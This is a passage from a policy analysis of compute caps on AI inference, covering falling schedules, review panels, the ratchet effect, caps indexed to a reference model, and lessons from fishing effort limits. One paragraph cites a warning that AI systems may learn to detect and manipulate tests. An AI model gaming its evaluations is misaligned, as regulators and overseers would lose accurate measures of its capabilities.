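Errors of this size are quite possible, since the plausible range is 2 to 8 for a cap on rated throughput and 1.5 to 5 for a cap on performed operations. A regulator who used the wrong definition and applied the threefold rate to performed operations, where the best estimate is 2, would probably make the cap several times too tight within five years.

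Choosing the assumed rate carefully helps only a little. The worst-case error is smallest at the geometric mean of the range. For rated throughput, that mean is 4, and the schedule could still be wrong by up to a factor of 2 a year in either direction, or 32 after five years. For performed operations, it is about 2.7, and the error could reach a factor of 20 after five years.

If the cap falls threefold once a year, an operator has to triple its inference efficiency by that date or lose up to two-thirds of its output. Cutting the cap by about 9% each month brings it to the same level after a year without the sudden drop.

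Another approach is to set the limit low at the start and leave room for progress. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and adds that recent progress looks much faster. Even at the threefold rate, developers could match DeepSeek-V3 within the limit after one year, and MIRI expected the treaty to take one or two years to come into force. The treaty could still achieve its main purpose of preventing superintelligence if unacceptably dangerous capabilities lie above those of the best existing models. MIRI hopes they do, but it isn't sure how far above they lie, and it thinks current models might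 already be close to some dangerous capabilities.

### Fixed dates, expert panels and delegated powers

The main advantage of a fixed schedule is that the cap falls unless someone acts to stop it. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a threshold changes only if both the United States and China agree. Scher and colleagues argue that this requirement protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax its limits. But an unchanged threshold permits more each year as inference becomes more efficient, so either country could let the limit loosen by vetoing every cut.

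A fixed schedule also gives companies time to plan, and regulators don't have to defend each cut separately. But it can't adjust to new evidence.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest regularly convening an expert panel to revise compute thresholds and giving regulators the power to act quickly on its advice. They also suggest using capability tests to determine the new thresholds, which would in effect tie the cap to measured performance.

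Frequent reviews limit how far an error can grow. Suppose the schedule is set for efficiency that triples each year, but efficiency actually grows fivefold. A panel that corrects the cap every year keeps it from becoming more than about 1.7 times too loose. With three years between reviews, the interval for conferences under MIRI's treaty, the cap can become about 4.6 times too loose. If an annual panel uses year-old data, it can become about 2.8 times too loose.

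These figures assume that the panel can measure the true rate, which is difficult. Even with 19 months of price data, Gundlach and colleagues could only narrow the yearly factor for the best-value open models on one science test to between 1.5 and 6.8. A panel with similar evidence couldn't tell a rate of 2 from a rate of 5. It would probably do better to estimate the total change since the cap began than each year's rate separately, because the same measurement error matters less when spread over a longer period.

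The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission change a compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects. According to the Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of such models have extra duties, but the law doesn't ban the models. The amendment clause, which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces in full, lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change.

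This power hasn't guaranteed quick updates. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dated from 2023, but that it hadn't committed to doing so. Observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

The direction of any change is also uncertain. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep its thresholds in line with the state of the art. When many ordinary models pass 10^25 FLOP, that could justify raising the threshold, even though each operation now yields more capability. This may make sense for a rule that identifies the most advanced models, but a cap that rose with the state of the art would not restrict it. A law that delegates power over a cap should therefore state that changes are meant to keep the permitted capability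 constant.

The best design is probably a default yearly cut, set by law, that a panel can adjust within limits. If the panel fails to agree, the default would apply, and the cap would keep falling at roughly the expected rate.

### Price caps and the ratchet effect

Economists have studied a similar problem in the regulation of monopolies. In 1983 the economist Stephen Littlechild proposed a limit on British Telecom's prices that would rise with inflation, as measured by the retail price index (RPI), minus an expected productivity gain, X:

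**next year's price limit = this year's limit × (1 + RPI inflation − X)**

X was 3% at first. If the company cut its costs faster than that, it kept the extra profit until the next review. The regulator then used what it had learned to set a new X, raising it to 4.5%, 6.25% and 7.5% at successive reviews.

A scheduled compute cap works much the same way, but the numbers are far larger. A threefold yearly cut equals an X of 67%. If a price regulator sets X at 3% when it should be 5%, prices are about 11% too high after five years, whereas the compute cap in the example becomes 13 times too loose.

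Reviews give companies a reason to hide how efficient they are, because a good result now leads to a tougher limit later. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman analysed it in a 1980 paper about managers who earn a bonus for beating a target. If a manager beats the target, the planner raises later targets by a fraction λ of the difference. When the manager discounts future income at a rate r per review period, the lasting value of an extra unit of output is:

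**share of the bonus kept = r ÷ (r + λ)**

With yearly reviews, a discount rate of 10% and a λ of one half, the manager keeps only 17% of the bonus, because higher targets offset the rest. With reviews every five years, the discount rate per review period is 61% and the manager keeps 55%.

Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole extended this work in 1985. In their model, the planner doesn't know how efficient a firm is and can't promise to ignore what it learns from the firm's results. An efficient firm may therefore imitate an inefficient one at first. The planner can either pay the firm more to reveal its efficiency or accept learning less about it.

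British regulators found such promises hard to keep. In 1994 Littlechild, by then the electricity regulator, set new price limits for regional distribution companies. A few months later, one company resisted a takeover bid by offering its shareholders large payments, which suggested that the limits were too generous. Littlechild reopened the review and tightened the limits.

An AI company could hide an efficiency gain from reviews by delaying the new model until after a decision, keeping its prices high, or using the new method only internally. A meter on its chips wouldn't reveal the improvement. But a company that hides a better model loses customers to rivals. If one cap applies to every company, the company that reveals a gain keeps its lead when the regulator lowers the cap. The ratchet effect should therefore be weaker with many competitors than with two or three, who could all benefit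 from hiding their gains.

Economists' standard replies to the ratchet effect don't transfer easily to compute caps:

- **Longer review periods** let companies benefit from their gains for longer. A price regulator wants companies to beat X, because customers benefit after the next review. For a compute regulator, gains above the assumed rate are exactly what loosens the cap.
- **Partial adjustment** takes back only some of each gain. If efficiency improves threefold a year and the regulator offsets half of that on a log scale, the cap still loosens by a factor of 1.7 a year.
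- **Comparison with other firms**, which Andrei Shleifer proposed in 1985, bases each company's limit on its rivals' performance, so revealing a gain doesn't tighten its own limit. Companies would then have different caps, which is hard to justify for a safety rule.

A fixed schedule avoids the ratchet effect because nothing a company reveals can change the next cut, but it leaves any error in the assumed rate uncorrected. Those errors grow quickly, so frequent reviews are probably better even if they lead companies to conceal some efficiency gains. The regulator can also gather its own evidence. MIRI's treaty would let the technical body test models from declared training runs and would protect whistleblowers who report violations.

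Hiding an efficiency gain is also less harmful here than in price regulation, because a gain that a company never uses doesn't loosen the cap. The danger is that the company uses it secretly, or saves up several gains and applies them all at once.

### Restricting research on efficiency

Governments could try to slow efficiency gains instead of lowering the cap to match them. Besides limiting training, MIRI's treaty would restrict research that greatly reduces the compute needed to develop general-purpose AI, research on training across scattered sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted, provided they didn't advance general capabilities.

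Scher and colleagues give three reasons. First, with steady threefold progress, inspectors would have to monitor chip clusters a third as large each year to keep the same control. The treaty initially covers clusters of more than 16 H100s, so the threshold would fall to a single H100 within about two and a half years and eventually reach consumer computers. Second, progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, almost two years' progress at the usual rate. Third, an entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute.

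A falling cap can offset steady efficiency gains but not an unexpected jump, so research limits would add protection that a schedule can't. They would also make the schedule more accurate. If they kept efficiency growth between 1.1x and 1.5x a year, a schedule that assumed 1.3x would be off by at most a factor of about 2.3 after five years.

A cap on inference, though, would need broader restrictions. The treaty's main clause on algorithms concerns training methods, so inference improvements such as better reuse of stored attention results might remain legal, although the commentary also mentions inference algorithms. The treaty would also restrict training runs above 10^22 FLOP to a list of approved techniques. A similar list for inference would have to cover serving software, which engineers change constantly.

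The main objection is that such limits would restrict much legitimate research and still be hard to enforce. Work that makes a dangerous system cheaper to run often makes a translation service cheaper too. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that if only compute were limited, better algorithms would keep raising capabilities. They cite as precedent the US law that makes some nuclear information secret from the moment someone creates it. Courts have not settled whether that law is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have decided it.

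Enforcement would depend on watching people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and useful experiments can be small. Eight H100s would have sufficed for about half of the innovations in Barnett's study, and the treaty lets anyone run 16 without monitoring.

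MIRI warns that the restrictions would be harder to verify if many people had access to AI systems that can do research. When Scher and colleagues drafted the treaty in 2025, they thought existing models probably couldn't do much to advance superintelligence. METR's more recent results on coding and optimisation tasks suggest that this may no longer be true. If so, inspectors would also have to check what existing models were working on, which would require the kind of control over inference that the treaty was designed to avoid.

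## Caps tied to the performance of a reference model

A schedule depends on a guess about how fast efficiency will improve. A regulator could instead measure the improvement and reset the cap to match:

**cap = K × the least FLOP/s that reaches a fixed reference performance at a fixed speed**

K is the number of models equivalent to the reference model that one system may run. Suppose the reference is a chat model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens per second, and no other model performs as well with less compute. One copy takes about 10^13 FLOP/s, so K is ten million under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. If someone later matches that model's performance with 10^12 FLOP/s, the cap falls to 10^19 FLOP/s. An operator who switches to the more efficient model can still run ten million copies.

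The fixed speed should be measured in tasks per hour. If the regulator fixed tokens per second instead, a model that did the same task in half the tokens would use as many FLOP/s as before, and the regulator would miss the efficiency gain.

Because the regulator counts operations directly, markups and hardware costs don't matter.

### From reference model to new cap

The regulator chooses a reference model, probably an existing one whose abilities lawmakers accept, and records its score on hidden tests. Companies can match that score with any design.

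The tests have to be large. On 400 questions, a model that gets about half of them right has a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, an error of 5 points corresponds to a factor of about 2 in compute, as much as a typical year of progress. With 10,000 questions, the margin shrinks to 1 point, which corresponds to an error of about 17% in compute. A test that large would be very expensive for agent tasks that take hours each.

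Next, the regulator looks for the system that reaches the score with the least compute. Companies could submit candidates, and the regulator could try open-weight models at different precisions and reasoning settings. With many candidates, some will pass by luck. If 20 models are all slightly too weak and each has a 16% chance of passing, at least one will pass 97% of the time, assuming their results are independent. The regulator should therefore retest the winner on new questions.

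The regulator then counts every operation the winning system performs to complete the tasks, including failed attempts and the work of any draft model. If the cap is on rated throughput, the chips must be fully loaded during the test, or the result will greatly overstate how much compute the system needs.

Finally, the regulator multiplies the result by K and announces the new cap. Known methods don't disappear, so the measured minimum should never rise. A falsely low result would keep the cap too low until someone corrected it, so companies would need a way to challenge the measurement.

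### Existing proposals and tools

Apparently nobody has specified a cap of this kind for inference. In the nearest proposal, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting a training threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. They would use a broad set of capability tests and keep a substantial safety margin while such tests remain imprecise. They don't say which tests to use or give a formula for the adjustment.

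Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, also argues for thresholds that adjust automatically, because the relationship between compute and performance changes too fast for a fixed number. Hooker's examples include a US threshold for consumer credit, which the government adjusts each year in line with consumer prices, and the EU's poverty line, set at 60% of median income.

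These two approaches would have opposite effects on a compute cap. Adjusting for prices keeps the real value of a threshold constant, and a cap indexed in a similar way would keep the permitted capability constant. A poverty line rises with incomes, so a cap set that way would rise as AI systems in general became more powerful. Hooker's own suggestion, to focus audits on the top 5% to 10% of models on a risk index, is closer to the poverty line. It suits choosing which models to inspect, but it wouldn't stop a cap from loosening.

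AI companies have used a related measure, effective compute, in their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines it by comparison with a baseline model. If a new model performs as well as the baseline would with four times the training compute, its effective compute is four times the baseline's. A developer could reach that level by doubling the compute and adopting methods twice as efficient.

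Under that policy, either a fourfold increase or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements made after pretraining triggered full safety testing. Anthropic measured these improvements in months because it had no metric for their effect. The lack of a metric is a serious gap for a cap on inference, since training a model to reason more briefly is one such improvement.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), no longer contains the fourfold trigger. Anthropic now promises a separate risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Another threshold depends partly on whether overall AI progress has doubled in speed. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.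 Anthropic admits that this threshold has been hard to define in practice, and a regulator would usually know less about the models than Anthropic does.

Compute-equivalent gain, which Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the same idea to a single technique. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. They estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed, such as better prompting and the use of tools, were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold. But a technique can score well on this measure and still increase the compute used for inference. For example, a model that gets better answers by writing ten times as many tokens uses more of the cap on each task.

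Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses "effective compute" in a sense that fits inference better:

**effective compute = physical compute × efficiency**

The result is the number of human researchers whose work the AI systems could do. An indexed cap would hold this number constant by lowering the physical compute allowed as efficiency rises. In Tadepalli's model, that would stop AI research from accelerating indefinitely, because the AI workforce could never grow. For this to work, the cap would have to cover all the compute a company uses for AI research, and the index would have to measure efficiency at that research.

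A regulator would also need a common scale for performance. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that it doesn't saturate as single tests do. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's version, it relies on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. In its standard form:

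**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))**

Here a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. If a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 scores about 73% on a test of difficulty 130 and 27% on a test of difficulty 150. A regulator could calculate the model's capability from either score, so it could retire an old test without losing the reference level.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* adapts the method to cybersecurity, combining about fifteen benchmarks into an index. A regulator could fix a level on such an index and track the least compute needed to reach it, but would need separate measurements of the number of operations used. Two models with the same overall score may also differ greatly at particular tasks.

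### A year in which chat and agents diverge

The choice of reference tasks can change the cap severalfold within a year. Suppose the cap starts at 10^20 FLOP/s, and a year later the reference chat service needs a tenth as much compute while long agent tasks need half as much. Gaps of this size are plausible, given how unevenly prices have fallen.

| What the cap follows | New cap | Chat allowed | Agent work allowed |
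|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 10^19 FLOP/s | Unchanged | One fifth |
| Long agent tasks | 5×10^19 FLOP/s | 5 times as much | Unchanged |
| Geometric mean of the two | 2.2×10^19 FLOP/s | 2.2 times as much | 0.45 times as much |

If the cap is lowered to offset efficiency gains in chat, operators have a tenth of the compute. Each operation does twice as much agent work as before, so the agent work they can do falls to a fifth of its earlier level. If the cap is instead lowered to offset gains in agent work, they have half the compute, but each operation does ten times as much chat, so the chat they can serve rises fivefold.

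The compromise cuts the cap by the geometric mean of 10 and 2, which is √20, or about 4.5. An ordinary average gives different caps depending on whether it is taken over the reductions or over the compute still needed. Averaging the 10-fold and 2-fold reductions gives a 6-fold cut and a cap of 1.7×10^19, while averaging the shares of the original compute that the tasks still need, 10% and 50%, gives 30% and a cap of 3×10^19. The geometric mean gives the same cap either way, and that cap is too loose for chat by the same factor as it is too tight for agents.

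The compromise gets worse over time. After five years at these rates, the cap would allow 56 times as much chat as at the start and one fifty-sixth as much agent work. No single cap can prevent this, because the gap between the two services grows fivefold each year wherever the cap is set.

The regulator should therefore tie the cap to the abilities that the law is meant to limit. If lawmakers worry mainly about autonomous systems, the cap should be tied to agent performance, and chat should be allowed to grow. Separate caps for agents and chat would work better in principle, but a meter records only operations, and an operator could build an agent from a long series of ordinary chat requests.

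### Hidden gains, worn-out tests and delays

The regulator can find efficient systems only among those it has access to. If a company secretly matches the reference model's performance with half the operations of the best known system, the cap is twice as loose for that company as intended. The ratchet effect gives companies a reason to keep such gains secret.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview shows how this can happen without any attempt to evade a rule. Anthropic found that its models' capabilities had started to improve faster, and traced this to advances by its human researchers. It considered the details too sensitive to publish, but gave external reviewers more information. A law could require developers to make similar confidential disclosures to the regulator. Rivals could help too, because if one of them publicly matched the reference model's performance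 with less compute, the cap would fall for everyone.

Leaked test questions cause the opposite error. A small model trained on them can seem to match the reference model, and the cap then falls too far. Companies at the limit wouldn't want this, but it can happen by accident. The regulator would need new questions regularly, and could run the reference model on them to check that they are as hard as the old ones. Since the model's weights don't change, a higher score means the new questions are easier. The regulator would need to keep a copy of the model for this, which is a good reason to choose one with open weights.

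Saturation is less of a problem for an indexed cap than for ordinary benchmarks. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench security challenges that Anthropic used, in all ten attempts at each, and Anthropic concluded that the test is no longer informative enough about the strongest models. But an indexed cap depends on the model that needs the least compute to reach a fixed score, so it doesn't matter if stronger models get everything right. The regulator only has to avoid tests on which the reference model itself scores close to 100%, because much weaker models could then appear to match it.

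Measurement also takes time. If the regulator resets the cap once a year using data that are six months old, those data will be eighteen months old just before the next reset. The regulator can reduce the error by lowering the cap on a schedule between measurements. The last column assumes that the regulator projects a threefold yearly improvement in efficiency from the date of its data.

| True loosening per year | Error with the index alone | Error with a threefold projection |
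|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 to 2.8 times too loose | 1.2 to 1.8 times too tight |
| 3 | 1.7 to 5.2 times too loose | None |
| 5 | 2.2 to 11 times too loose | 1.3 to 2.2 times too loose |

If efficiency improves fivefold a year, the index alone can be almost as far off as a schedule that assumes threefold yearly gains and hasn't been corrected for five years. But the index's error stops growing, unlike the schedule's. Combining the two works much better than using either alone, because each new measurement corrects the schedule's projection.

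An index of overall capability might show a sudden speed-up, but it would be a poor basis for changing the projected rate. Anthropic found that the size of the acceleration varied significantly with the data and method. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on the same system card, gives a range from 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier pace, depending on where the analyst places the break in the trend. Anthropic also cautions that the measurement reflects the work that went into building a model, not what the model will contribute to its successors.

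### New capabilities and price indices

Statistical agencies have long measured the prices of products whose quality keeps changing. When a shop starts selling a better computer in place of an older one, the agency estimates how much of the price difference pays for the improvement and leaves that part out of its inflation figure. An indexed cap would also hold quality constant, but would track operations instead of prices.

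Price indices handle new products badly. Mobile phones went on sale in the United States in 1983 but didn't enter the country's consumer price index until 1998, so the index missed years of falling prices. In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, and attributed more than half of the error to new products and quality changes.

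A compute index that leaves out new abilities would probably make the cap too loose. In Roodman and Bye's data, the cost of a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, so an index based on an ageing reference model is likely to understate how quickly newer abilities become cheaper.

Some new abilities can't be matched by any number of reference models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* criticises standard models of research for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a leading researcher. K has the same weakness, because it treats a stronger model as equal to some number of weaker ones.

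For example, a developer might release a model that needs 100 times as much compute per copy as the reference model but can do research that no team of reference models could. An operator with a K of ten million could run 100,000 copies of it. The cap would not change, because matching the reference model's performance would take no less compute than before.

Statistical agencies bring in a new product by linking the old index to the new one at a date when they have prices for both. A regulator could do the same by making the stronger model the new reference and setting K at 100,000, so that the cap doesn't jump. But this would permit 100,000 copies of the stronger model. If that is too many, the regulator has to choose a lower K based on how dangerous the model is, which the index doesn't measure.

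A consumer price index gives more weight to the things people spend more on. If a compute index similarly gave more weight to the tasks people use AI for most, it could track everyday chat while the cap loosened or tightened for the work that concerns lawmakers.

### Limiting capability directly

If a regulator can measure capability well enough to set a compute cap, it could instead ban systems that are too capable. This ban wouldn't loosen as inference became more efficient, and it wouldn't restrict harmless services that use a lot of compute.

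*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) covers thresholds based on compute, capability and risk. Raman and colleagues note that compute has become the usual first filter for finding models that need closer evaluation. Capability is closer to what lawmakers care about, but they still consider it an imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend safety margins because risk estimates are so uncertain.

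Al Ramiah and colleagues reply that capability tests are more useful for calibrating a compute threshold than for triggering a ban. No set of tests can cover every way an advanced system might fail, including ways nobody has thought of, but tests can show that a familiar level of performance now takes half as much compute. A ban triggered by a test gives no protection against a dangerous ability that the test misses. A badly calibrated compute cap is too loose or too tight by some factor, but it still limits the system.

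Anthropic's experience supports part of this argument. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they might miss emerging risks. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in great detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It also warns that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Manipulation of test results would probably do less harm to the calibration of an indexed cap than to a direct limit. A direct limit fails if the results understate what even one dangerous model can do, whereas an indexed cap only needs results that reflect the real ability of some of the most efficient models, and the regulator can choose which models to test.

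The case for calibration still depends on the compute needed for dangerous abilities falling about as fast as the compute needed for the tested tasks, and it may not. If compute needs fall tenfold a year for the dangerous abilities but threefold for the tested tasks, an indexed cap will be about 400 times too loose for the dangerous abilities after five years. A direct limit is therefore better where regulators have a reliable test for a specific danger, such as help with making biological weapons. An indexed cap is more useful against dangers that nobody can test for yet, but it needs a wide safety margin because nobody can check how fast it is loosening for those dangers.

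## What fishing effort limits show about input controls

Fisheries managers have decades of experience with limits that loosen as technology improves. Many regulate fishing effort instead of the catch. They cap the number of boats, their engine power, the length of their nets or their days at sea. Boats and days are easier to count than fish, much as computing operations are easier to measure than AI capabilities.

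How much a fleet catches also depends on its technology and on the stock:

**catch = effort × catchability × stock**

If managers measure effort in boat-days, catchability is the share of the stock that one boat takes in a day. A larger net sweeps more of the seabed per hour. Sonar shows skippers where the fish are, and satellite navigation lets them return to a good spot. Each of these raises catchability, so the same number of permitted days yields more fish from the same stock. Researchers call this technological creep, or effort creep.

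### Estimates of technological creep

In a 2019 review, Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly estimated that fishing power, a boat's ability to catch fish, grows by about 2% a year on average. The review covered 51 case studies with data from 1860 to 2011, according to The Ubyssey's *'Technological creep' in fishing technology presents resource management challenge*. Their university, UBC, said that at that rate ten boats would have the power of 20 a generation later, and that managers usually ignore the change. Ole Eigaard and colleagues reviewed improvements in engines, nets, deck machinery and electronics, and estimated a higher average of 3.2% a year.

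Individual fleets differ a lot from these averages. In Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery, fishing power rose sixfold between 1970 and 2021, about 3.6% a year, while the Pacific tuna fleet has shown no clear increase since 2008. Growth also comes in bursts. Wang and Wang (2012), in *A Retrospective Evaluation of Sustainable Yields for Australia’s Northern Prawn Fishery*, assumed 5% a year for 1988 to 1992, when prawn boats adopted GPS and plotters, and 1.5% to 2.5% a year afterwards.

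The usual measures of fishing effort can miss the cause of a change in catch rates, because managers don't traditionally record details such as gear type and crew size that may substantially affect those rates. Marchal, Andersen and colleagues found in *Impact of technological creep on fishing effort and fishing mortality* that Danish and French trawlers had gradually switched to towing two nets.

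### Fishing days in the Pacific tuna fishery

Eight Pacific island states, the Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA), manage the world's largest tuna fishery together with Tokelau. In December 2007, the PNA introduced the Vessel Day Scheme, which caps the days that purse seiners, ships that catch tuna by encircling a school with a net, may fish in their waters (PNA, 2010). The states use a formula to divide the total among themselves and sell the days to fishing companies. A day spent searching counts even if the crew never sets the net.

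The scheme's rules require a yearly briefing on effort creep, so that the states can reduce the number of days if necessary. For the latest briefing, *Examining indicators of effort creep in the WCPO purse seine fishery* (Hamer and Teears, 2026) tracked how often crews set their nets, how much they caught per set and per day, and how large their ships were. It also divided the daily catch of skipjack, the main species, by the estimated size of the stock.

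None of the main catch measures showed a clear upward trend between 2008 and 2024. Crews set their nets just under once per fishing day throughout. The big gains came earlier, from 1990 to about 2007, when catches per set around floating objects rose as crews switched from natural logs to drifting rafts with tracking buoys. Catches from free-swimming schools showed no such rise.

Most buoys now also carry acoustic sensors that estimate how many fish are under the raft, yet catches per set have stayed level. Hamer and Teears suggest that the sensors may not be accurate enough to help much. The rules may also have limited gains, because a ship can't follow a promising raft into another country's waters without buying days there. An input cap may therefore stay effective for longer when other rules prevent operators from fully using a new technique.

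WCPFC's *CMM 2016-01 20*, a 2016 measure, required the PNA states to keep purse-seine effort in their waters at 2010 levels. The limit was constant, with no automatic cut for effort creep. The states have had little reason to add one, because the spawning stock of skipjack has been fairly stable since about 2010.

This result depends on measuring fishing days and stock size, both of which are difficult. Crews increasingly recorded searching as travel, so their logbooks understated fishing days, and the researchers switched to satellite tracking. The stock estimate matters even more. Hamer and Teears note that with the 2022 stock assessment, daily catching ability seemed to rise by about 2% a year, which would add up to 37% over 16 years. The trend disappeared with the 2025 assessment. If the stock were shrinking, steady catches per set could also hide a rise in catching ability.

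### Repeated cuts in the Northern Prawn Fishery

The Northern Prawn Fishery lies off Australia's tropical coast, and its trawlers mainly catch banana and tiger prawns. More than 300 boats worked there at its peak. The Australian Fisheries Management Authority (AFMA) still controls the fishery by limiting boats, nets and seasons, and has changed those limits many times.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
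| 1987 | Boats had to tow two nets instead of four, until about 2006 |
| 2000 | A limit on total net length replaced limits based on vessel size and engine power |
| 2005 | Permitted net length fell by 25% |
| 2005 to 2009 | The fleet shrank from 89 boats to 52, mostly through a government buyback |
| 2008 | Permitted net length for tiger prawns rose by 33% |
| 2026 | Permitted net length fell by 31% |

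Boat owners responded to each kind of limit by improving whatever it didn't restrict. They relied more on longer nets while the rules restricted hulls and engines, then bought stronger engines after the rules restricted nets. *Revision of the NPF fishing power data series and model* (Parker, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports that average engine power rose from 378 to 450 kilowatts between 2008 and 2022. The share of boats towing four nets rose from 28% to 96% by 2021, and crews used thinner netting, which probably reduces drag.

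AFMA tried to offset the advantage of towing four nets instead of two. According to AFMA, before the 2026 cut each fishing right allowed 9 centimetres of net for a boat towing two nets and 8.1 for a boat towing four. That 10% reduction is enough to cancel a gain of about 11%. A 2005 study had estimated the gain at 10% to 16% if boats kept the same speed, and 19% to 26% if they kept the same engine power. Parker and colleagues think the true gain was probably higher because engines became more powerful.

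To measure creep, researchers fit a statistical model to each boat's daily catch that accounts for hours trawled, location, season and equipment. They compare actual catches with those of a hypothetical standard boat. About half the sixfold rise in fishing power came from boats being able to sweep a larger area of seabed. Navigation and other electronics also contributed.

The model cannot easily isolate the effect of a new device when boats adopt it quickly, usually within three years of the first boat to do so. If the whole fleet installs GPS and catches rise, the cause could be the GPS or a larger stock. Researchers therefore fixed some of the effects in advance, partly by asking the industry. In earlier tests, fixing effects in advance always gave higher estimates of fishing power than estimating them from the data. The estimation also excludes the latest two years because reports of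 new equipment arrive late.

The fishery's scientists multiply boat-days by fishing power to estimate how heavily the fleet is fishing. For a given target, a 4% rise in fishing power means about 4% fewer days, so the calculation works rather like a capability-indexed cap. The recommended number of days also depends on prawn and fuel prices, because AFMA aims for the greatest long-term profit.

For years, rising efficiency offset cuts in fishing effort, as Dichmont (2006) described in *Management strategies for an input-controlled fishery*. Scientists judged both species of tiger prawn overfished in 2002. Later cuts were much larger, and boat-days for tiger prawns fell by 62%, from 12,736 in 2000 to 4,889 in 2009. Even with efficiency rising by 1.5% to 2.5% a year, effective effort fell by 52% to 56%. The stocks recovered within a few years.

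The cuts may even have gone too far. Wang and Wang calculated that keeping 89 boats would have brought in 40% more tiger prawns on average from 2006 to 2009, and A$17 million more profit before crew costs. The stocks looked healthiest in their lower-creep scenario, which they considered more realistic. The assumed creep rate therefore affects whether the cuts look necessary or excessive.

AFMA cut the permitted length of net in 2026 mainly for economic reasons. It concluded that the fishery had been in poor economic condition since 2019 and that the cut would raise the fishery's long-term returns. AFMA had put off the decision at its previous meeting for lack of information, while operators disagreed about the fishery's prospects. The chance to fish for more days in a longer season was also a significant factor in the decision, according to AFMA's *Final NPRAG OOS March Minutes* (2026).

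The new limit on fishing days may not restrict anyone. AFMA's *Final NPRAG May 2026 minutes* (2026) give a recommended total of 4,546 boat-days for tiger prawns in 2026, about 25% more than the fleet fished in 2025. If 36 boats take part, that is 126 days each, but the season is only 122 days long.

The same assessment found that fishing power had been fairly stable since 2019 and that neither tiger prawn species was overfished. Even so, the 2025 catch of brown tiger prawns, 106 tonnes, was the lowest on record. The scientists concluded that this stock had become less productive around 2000, probably because of the climate, and that fishing alone couldn't explain why it hadn't returned to its earlier size.

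### Catch quotas

A quota limits the catch directly, so better boats don't loosen it. Australia moved its Eastern Tuna and Billfish Fishery from effort limits to catch quotas in 2011. But under a quota, a crew can throw back less valuable fish to save its allowance for better ones, which is called high-grading. The Australian Fisheries Management Authority found unusually high discards in the fishery in 2024 and 2025, and heard reports that crews were waiting for higher prices later in the year. It raised the yellowfin tuna quota by 20%, partly to reduce discards. If discards don't fall, it may require crews to keep all their fish or count discards against their quotas.

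The government also planned quotas for the Northern Prawn Fishery, but AFMA still manages it by net length. Prawns are short-lived and their numbers vary widely from year to year, so a quota set in advance can easily be wrong. Trawlers also catch several species together, and *Targeting ability and output controls in Australia's multi-species Northern Prawn Fishery* (Pascoe, Punt and Dichmont, 2010) found that crews had limited ability to choose among them. A boat that had used up its quota for one species might therefore have to discard that species while fishing for another.

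For banana prawns, AFMA instead closes the season early if the average daily catch falls below a trigger, which was 425 kilograms per boat in 2025. This rule adjusts fishing to the year's stock without a forecast of its size. But more efficient boats can stay above the trigger with fewer prawns in the water, so creep can loosen it as well.

*Are input controls required in individual transferable quota fisheries* (Emery, Green and colleagues, 2023) points out that quotas may also weaken control over other effects of fishing. *Management challenges from technological development in commercial fisheries* (Eigaard) recommends combining input and output limits to suit each fishery.

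An output quota would be harder to define for AI than for tuna, which can be weighed, because a million tokens can be trivial or dangerous. Operators with a fixed allowance of tokens would have a reason to use it on their most valuable work, much as crews high-grade their catch by discarding less valuable fish. That could favour the most capable models.

### Fishing power and compute efficiency

Applying the fisheries research to a compute cap is an analogy, and the clearest difference between the two cases is speed. Fishing power doubles in about 23 years if it grows 3% a year, while compute efficiency doubles in under eight months if it triples each year. The last column shows how long each rate takes to cancel a 31% cut in the permitted input.

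| What improves | Yearly gain | Doubling time | Time to cancel a 31% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing power, Palomares and Pauly | 2% | 35 years | 19 years |
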